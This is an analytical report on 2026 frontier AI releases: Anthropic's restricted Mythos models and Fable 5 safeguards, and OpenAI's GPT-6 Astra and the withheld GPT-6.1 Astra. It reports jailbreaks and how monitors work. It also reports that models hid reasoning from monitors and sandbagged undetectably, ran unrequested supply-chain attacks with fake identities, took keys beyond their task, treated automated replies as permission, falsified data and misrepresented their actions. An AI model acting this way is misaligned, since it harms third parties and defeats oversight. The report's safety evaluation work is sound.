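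Small increases also accumulate. Suppose ten more companies release unprotected models, and each model raises the chance of success by another 0.2 percentage points. Each release is compared with a starting point that includes the earlier ones, so it adds only 0.08 events a year and stays within a marginal limit of 0.2. After the tenth release, the chance of success is 5%, and AI is responsible for 1.6 extra events a year, eight times the limit. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about open-weight models when they tested gpt-oss.

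The comparison is also easy to get wrong. A company can test its own safeguards for months but usually knows much less about a rival's. If it wants to launch, it has an incentive to conclude that the rival's safeguards are weak.

Defenders of marginal comparison can reply that companies should disclose when they rely on it and keep a minimum standard regardless. OpenAI's three conditions and Anthropic's reports partly do this. Disclosure lets outsiders add up the risks that each company leaves out of its own calculation, but only if the companies also publish absolute estimates.

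The minimum standard helps less if it can fall along with competitors' safeguards. If every company but one adopted OpenAI's rule, their safeguards could fall almost to the level of that one company's. Anthropic's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections doesn't depend on competitors, so it provides a better minimum for the threats it covers. The developer in the example could similarly promise never to let more than 40% of attackers through, however weak its rivals' safeguards became.

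Even so, ten companies could keep such promises, disclose everything, and together still create more risk than any of them would accept alone. To prevent this, someone has to set a limit for all of them. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, a marginal comparison is useful evidence about what a release would change, but it is a poor reason to relax a safeguard that the developer is able to keep.

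## April–June 2026: Restricted access instead of general release

A developer that is clearly ahead of its rivals can't argue that attackers already have something just as good. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave only selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it to the public.

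### How restricting access reduces risk

Restricted release treats risk only by limiting who can use the model. The model's capability doesn't change, and a vetted user gets the same help that an attacker with access would, so the inherent risk stays the same.

Restricting access most directly reduces the number of people who can misuse the model. Suppose 40 attackers a year want its help, as in the earlier worked example, and one in 50 steals or borrows an account. The residual risk is then 40 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.016 extra harmful events a year, even if the model never refuses a request.

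The developer also knows who its users are. It can set security requirements before granting access, trace misuse to an organisation and revoke its access. An established company has much more to lose than someone with an anonymous account.

Finally, restriction gives defenders time. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the risks, but a model that finds software flaws can also help defenders fix those flaws before wider release. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker can't use that flaw against them, whichever model the attacker has. This argument is weaker in biology, where developing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a software flaw.

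### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so they could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws.

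Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similarly capable models before long, perhaps including some that would not release them safely, and wanted defenders to start before then. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model.

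Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without releasing the model commercially. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

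The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

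The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but did not conclude that it could defeat a well-defended one. This finding is narrower than Anthropic's own claims, but it still supports caution because many real networks are poorly defended.

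On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among the new members.

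### One model in two forms

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It made a general release one week later, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

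Anthropic released the new model on 9 June as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but differ in safeguards and access.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access at launch | The general public | Existing users of Mythos Preview, mainly Glasswing partners |
| Cybersecurity requests | Classifiers block them, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead | The model answers |
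| Biology and chemistry requests | Opus 4.8 usually answers most of them | Safeguards lifted only for selected researchers, at a later date |
| Storage of conversations for safety checks | 30 days | 30 days |

Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes cyber safeguards in which a probe screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably reach only harmless material.

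In a test of building working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If the classifiers worked, users of the public version would get roughly Opus 4.8's level of capability at this task.

Most of the evidence suggested that Fable 5's safeguards were hard to defeat. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, although contestants attacked Opus 4.8 running similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

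AISI's results were less reassuring. Within hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole long task. AISI was still improving its method when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and relied on monitoring and rapid repairs after that.

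Anthropic added the safeguards even though its own rules did not clearly require all of them. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers because the model could not conduct novel operations entirely by itself.

### The biological threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1, as it had earlier models, and judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

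The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on a harmless version of the problem. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included plant disease specialists. Two of the teams without specialists beat all three with them, and graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests the model made up for missing expertise, but there were only six teams and all of them used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

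Other evidence counted against CB-2:

- The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that experts considered new.
- It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on with the plan regardless.
- In a trial of catastrophic scenarios, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps.
- Getting the best work from it still took considerable scientific skill.

Anthropic also had no way to check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

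The judgement depends on the difference between replacing experts and helping them. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could speed up a skilled weapons team and materially improve its chances of success. That is a serious increase in risk, even though it doesn't meet the definition of CB-2. Because of that risk, the company blocked most biology and chemistry on Fable 5. In both biology and cybersecurity, it chose stronger safeguards than a strict reading of its thresholds would have required.

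Anthropic described the remaining risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain. One reason was that it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued the order as an export control. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

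The government's letter gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

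Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor because less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its view, the prompt had unlocked only requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would stop nearly all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

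This is the marginal-risk argument again, applied to a failed safeguard. It is stronger here than as a reason for a launch, because Anthropic could run the same tasks on the other models and compare the results directly. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and it had a strong interest in getting its product back. AISI's progress before the launch also gave the government some reason to worry about what might come next.

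Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

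On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Revising a decision after release

Anthropic could withdraw the models on the day of the order because it ran them itself. The government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but a public service that doesn't check nationality can't exclude only foreigners, so the withdrawal was much broader than the order. Defenders lost Mythos 5 as well, although the Amazon report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. A developer that may have to restrict a model later should therefore work out before launch which users it can tell apart and whether it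 could maintain access for essential defenders.

The dispute lasted partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to reopen the decision. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
3. How much effort does it take to turn into an attack?
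4. How easily can someone else find it?

The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first question, and a published universal jailbreak would score high on at least the second and fourth. A common scale would help companies and governments describe a finding in the same terms. However, the dispute was over when a developer should withdraw its model, and Anthropic did not propose a score for that.

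The new classifier addressed only one jailbreak technique. If that technique was the whole problem, the classifier was a reasonable fix, and temporarily blocking the affected requests might have been enough in the meantime. But if the government was concerned that people would keep finding jailbreaks, blocking one changed little, and the promises of earlier testing and faster reporting mattered more.

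### Costs and objections

Restricted access keeps out many people who would use the model well. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its protein design work about ten times faster, yet most biologists got answers from Opus 4.8 instead. Zvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In cybersecurity, Glasswing had around 200 members after its expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

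Developers usually restrict access through trusted-access schemes, in which users apply, prove who they are and what they do, and receive only the capabilities their work requires. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place, so that a dishonest biologist would get no help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when Anthropic upgraded both models in September, it made Fable 5.1 public and kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened a cyber programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

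Wider access reduces the protection, though. Suppose 200 organisations have 50 accounts each, and thieves take over one account in 10,000 every year. That would be one stolen account a year, or 1,000 if 200,000 organisations had access. A thief might also share an account with many others, so there can be more attackers with access than stolen accounts. Monitoring helps, but an attacker using a security company's account may be hard to distinguish from its staff.

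Limiting access to a small group does not make a model secure. According to VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of launch. Stolen weights would be worse than a stolen account because Anthropic could not shut off access to them.

Another objection is that the developer chooses who benefits. Several Glasswing partners are among the world's richest technology companies, and they could repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic's explanation is that an attack on these partners would harm the most people. That is a good reason to put them first, but a weaker reason to leave the choice to a company that also sells to them.

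Fable 5's limits on helping to develop other frontier models raise this concern more strongly. Anthropic said such help could speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but Zvi thought the motive might be partly competitive. Anthropic had also planned to weaken some answers to these requests without telling the user. It dropped that plan within 48 hours of the launch after strong criticism, and users now see when Opus 4.8 takes over.

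Restricting access also offers less protection once rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. By the time it launched Fable 5, AISI had already found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, matching AISI's first result for Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the OpenAI model in AISI's chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the result may not describe the model the public could use.

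The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and repairing them. An attacker with the next comparable model could still exploit any flaw that a partner had found but not repaired.

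## August–September 2026: The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic held back its strongest cyber model until it had safeguards for a public version. Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra, a general-purpose model that it thought might belong at the highest level of its framework. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it began to suspect this, and published an unusually long account of its tests.

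### Four weeks in August

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring the model whenever it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent, including during training and testing.

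OpenAI had taken similar precautions in 2025, but this time they were more disruptive, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The Hugging Face incident in July was another reason for stronger safeguards, although Astra played no part in it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the incident, and kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

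On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. The release began on 3 September, the same day OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains most of the evidence. The public therefore could not examine that evidence before the release.

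### What made Astra Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the wording about unknown flaws, so this was probably the condition that it thought Astra had met.

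Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training, which would make the score less informative. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on this test, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

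The strongest evidence came from long exercises on real, widely used software. Experts supervised for safety but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

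Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported a large improvement but a less extreme result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. The company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

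OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. It chose the stricter reading, which was sensible because wrongly choosing the looser one would have meant weaker safeguards on a model that could already break into a current browser.

Later evidence supported the designation. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

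AISI had switched off Astra's safeguards, so the test measured inherent risk. It was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the network had no security staff to respond and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

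OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, like its recent predecessors, and found that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. The case for release therefore depended mainly on cybersecurity.

### The safeguards

OpenAI planned for two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user might get its help with an attack, or the model might attack a target nobody had asked it to attack. The company's worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

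| Safeguard | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to refuse harmful cyber requests, including disguised ones | Some disguised requests still succeed |
| Activation classifiers | They look for signs in the model's internal activity that it is about to write something harmful, and pause the answer for a check | OpenAI uses them only for higher-risk uses |
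| Misuse monitors | A fast classifier picks out relevant conversations, and a second model decides which answers to block | An attacker can split a project into harmless-looking steps |
| Rules for high-risk accounts | The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitors consider more of the user's activity | OpenAI first has to identify the account as risky |
| Misalignment monitoring | Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or end a task | Harm can happen before they intervene |
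| Limits on advanced cyber work | A small group of testers gets access first, then vetted defenders | Someone could steal a vetted account |

Misalignment monitoring was new for OpenAI's customers, although the company already used a similar system internally. It is less effective for some requests from other companies' software, which reach OpenAI with nothing to link them into one conversation. The monitor can still raise an alert about these requests, but it can't follow the whole task or stop it automatically.

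The limits on advanced work greatly restricted what users could do. Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, relaxes some of the model's restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra produced a demonstration exploit 2.4% of the time with ordinary access and 92% of the time under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Some limits remain under the programme, where Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

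In effect, OpenAI combined a general release with a restricted one, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These figures also indicate how much an attacker could gain by taking over a defender's account, which explains why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

Three results featured prominently in OpenAI's case that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

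| Test | What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks | Harmful requests that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Decoy targets | Runs in which the model attacked a decoy | 56% | 0% |
| Simulated internal tasks | Serious flags across 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 |

In the jailbreak test, which concerns misuse, OpenAI counted how often each model refused prompts that AI attackers had written to defeat earlier models. These prompts were bound to be hard for Sol, so the gap between Sol and Astra is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

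This test covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and monitors that an attacker would also have to get past. But it counted only single tries. An attacker who made five independent tries, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals about 36% of the time. OpenAI also ran tests in which attackers could adapt over several turns and try repeatedly, and Astra did better than earlier models on those too.

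The tests of the complete system are more relevant to residual risk. OpenAI's automated attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. The attackers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which include how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how capable the model remains when jailbroken.

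The decoy test examines what a model does when its user has no harmful intent. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added an easier way to get the answer, which required breaking into a system outside the task. A well-behaved model should leave that system alone even after failing repeatedly at the real problem. Sol attacked it in more than half of its runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the real problem in 1.3% of its runs. Both models ran without their cyber safeguards.

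OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally. The result is good evidence that Astra avoids this kind of shortcut. But the test used only two kinds of decoy system, and OpenAI warns that making no attacks in this test doesn't mean Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

The simulated tasks were closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took real coding conversations between its employees and its models, cut each one off at a certain point, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. Another model imitated the tools. A monitor then flagged anything that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service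 and used the key to read workplace messages.

At the rate in this test, Astra would receive about 630 serious flags per million tasks, compared with about 1,350 for Sol. Astra did better overall but received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI considers the simulation more useful for estimating risk inside the company than among customers, who use the model differently.

### A model that is harder to monitor

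OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists these improvements but also reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which was an important setback. The model writes out some of its reasoning before it answers or acts, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of trouble. Astra often writes less than Sol does and leaves out details that a monitor would need.

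Astra can also control its written reasoning much more precisely than Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with this skill could hide a plan from a monitor that reads only its reasoning.

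OpenAI tested that possibility by telling Astra to attack a decoy. When the instructions also mentioned that a monitor would read Astra's reasoning, the model wrote much less of it, and none in some successful attacks, though nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every attack. The monitor that OpenAI uses for customers also sees both.

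A model's actions reveal less when the harm is subtle. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor designed to look for this behaviour in the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it deliberately underperformed in secret. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, this mainly casts doubt on low scores, in this case those that kept Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.

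OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing the model anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which staff told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions in the company's other tests. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

However, some of the evidence for good behaviour also depends on monitoring. In the simulated internal tasks, the monitor judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, so if Astra wrote less about what it was doing, the monitor might have flagged it less often for the same conduct. The decoy test is less vulnerable to this because it measured attacks directly. But a model might still behave well in that test because it suspects a trap, and its reasoning is the main place to look for signs of that.

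OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well.

### AISI's test of unrequested attacks

On 28 September, AISI published a less favourable result from its pre-release testing of Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. AISI had already identified unauthorised actions by AI agents, including an attempted supply-chain attack, during its own tests in July.

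AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra could continue with the challenge or look for help by attacking systems on the internet. Other AI models simulated all of these systems, so the attacks could not harm anyone. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

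Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. In some runs, it first made useful contributions to a project to gain the developers' trust.

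Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behavior. The system card reports it in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI later published a much higher rate, 29.2%. The 12% and 29.2% figures presumably come from different versions of the test, so neither should be treated as Astra's general rate of misconduct.

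Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is an improvement, but it offers little protection if the model will accept an automatic message as approval. A company that runs Astra unattended overnight could easily have a system that replies this way.

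The main limitation, according to AISI, was that Astra may have recognized that the environment was simulated. Its reasoning often mentioned this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it is sure that nothing is real. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated and then attacked them. AISI thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

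### Do the results conflict?

OpenAI found that Astra attacked unauthorised targets far less often than Sol, while AISI found that it did so more often. Both findings can be right because the tests gave the model different opportunities for misconduct. OpenAI's decoy was a shortcut close to the assigned task, similar to the one in the Hugging Face incident. AISI's test required a long campaign against outside developers and gave the model an ambiguous reply when it asked for permission. Astra may have learned to avoid the first kind of misconduct but not the second.

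Another difference is that OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while AISI's headline figure is for completed ones. Astra is a better hacker than Sol, so it would complete more attacks even if both models tried equally often. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unauthorised attack activity than Sol.

The jailbreak result doesn't conflict with AISI's. It measures whether Astra refuses users who ask for something harmful, and nobody in AISI's test asked for anything harmful. A model could refuse every malicious request and still break into a system to finish a legitimate task.

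AISI's result conflicts with OpenAI's broader conclusion from its tests that Astra was "far more likely" than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. That was true in the situations OpenAI tested. OpenAI knew of AISI's early results, which it summarised in the system card. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations to stress that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

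### From the evidence to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's argument for release has two parts. On misuse, it argues that an attacker would have to get past refusals, classifiers, monitors and account checks, and would still lack the access that vetted defenders have. On unauthorised actions, it argues that Astra rarely takes them and that monitoring will contain many of those it does take. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. The group and the leadership both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. The system card contains only a summary of that report.

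The argument about misuse is the stronger of the two, because it rests on several layers of protection and on tests against people trying to defeat them. But OpenAI leaves several important quantities out of the public version:

- how long a skilled attacker would need to defeat the complete set of cyber safeguards
- how often the layers fail on the same request
- how many people are likely to attempt a severe attack, and how much Astra would help them
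- how much residual risk would have been too much

OpenAI trained Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail together. OpenAI doesn't report how well this worked, or describe the same precaution for cybersecurity.

Comparisons with Sol can't fill these gaps, because Astra is more dangerous when its safeguards fail. On the jailbreak test, Sol let through 41% of the attacks and Astra 8.5%, about a fifth as many. But if refusals were the only safeguard and the expected harm from each successful jailbreak were more than five times greater with Astra, Astra would still pose the greater risk. OpenAI's figures show that the safeguards improved greatly, but not that the residual risk fell.

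The argument about unauthorised actions is weaker. It depends on the model behaving well in situations that nobody has tested, and AISI had found a situation in which it did not. AISI ran that test without the normal cyber safeguards, so the monitors might have stopped the attacks. OpenAI could have repeated the test with every safeguard switched on and published how many attacks got through, which would have been much closer to a measurement of residual risk.

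OpenAI had some good reasons to go ahead. It can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, it started with stricter limits than it intends to keep, and defenders can use Astra to fix flaws. These reasons support a cautious release, but they don't show what standard OpenAI applied. An outsider who read the whole system card could reasonably agree that the safeguards were strong without being able to tell whether they were strong enough.

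### What outsiders checked

Several organisations tested parts of OpenAI's case before the release.

| Claim | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Astra has much greater cyber capability | Irregular | Supported, though Astra solved none of the hardest challenges |
| Its cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks | Four private companies | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Its biology safeguards are stronger | SecureBio | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with Sol's 66.2% |
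| It behaves better than Sol | AISI and Apollo Research | Mixed |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor | AISI | Found abilities that could help it evade monitors, but did not test whether it would |

Apollo's results show why the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rate substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

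The outside tests were also short. Apollo had three days, and AISI did not manage to test how well monitors would work when Astra carried out long tasks with tools, the situation OpenAI's new monitoring is for. These organisations examined the model or particular safeguards. OpenAI does not name anyone outside the company who reviewed the full Safeguards Report or agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

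## September–December 2026: Withheld models and safety cases

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. It had planned to release the new model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

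### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short of the company's standards, CBS News reported. According to Jain, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and the user's authorisation, and it did not communicate well enough about what it had done.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up too easily. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might find that it has no permission to read a database. A lazy agent would stop there, while an overeager one would look for somebody's password. The user would probably want the agent to try the permitted options and then ask. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy than earlier models, but also worse at staying within scope.

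Other details come only from press accounts of Jain's interview with the Journal. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that it obscured or misrepresented its actions more often than earlier models. Together these faults are worse, because a user who relies on the model's own report may never learn that it exceeded its authority. None of these accounts includes a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

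The accounts also attribute the decision to the company without naming the person or panel that made it. The faults don't correspond to any capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But after the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, and it appears to have kept that promise here.

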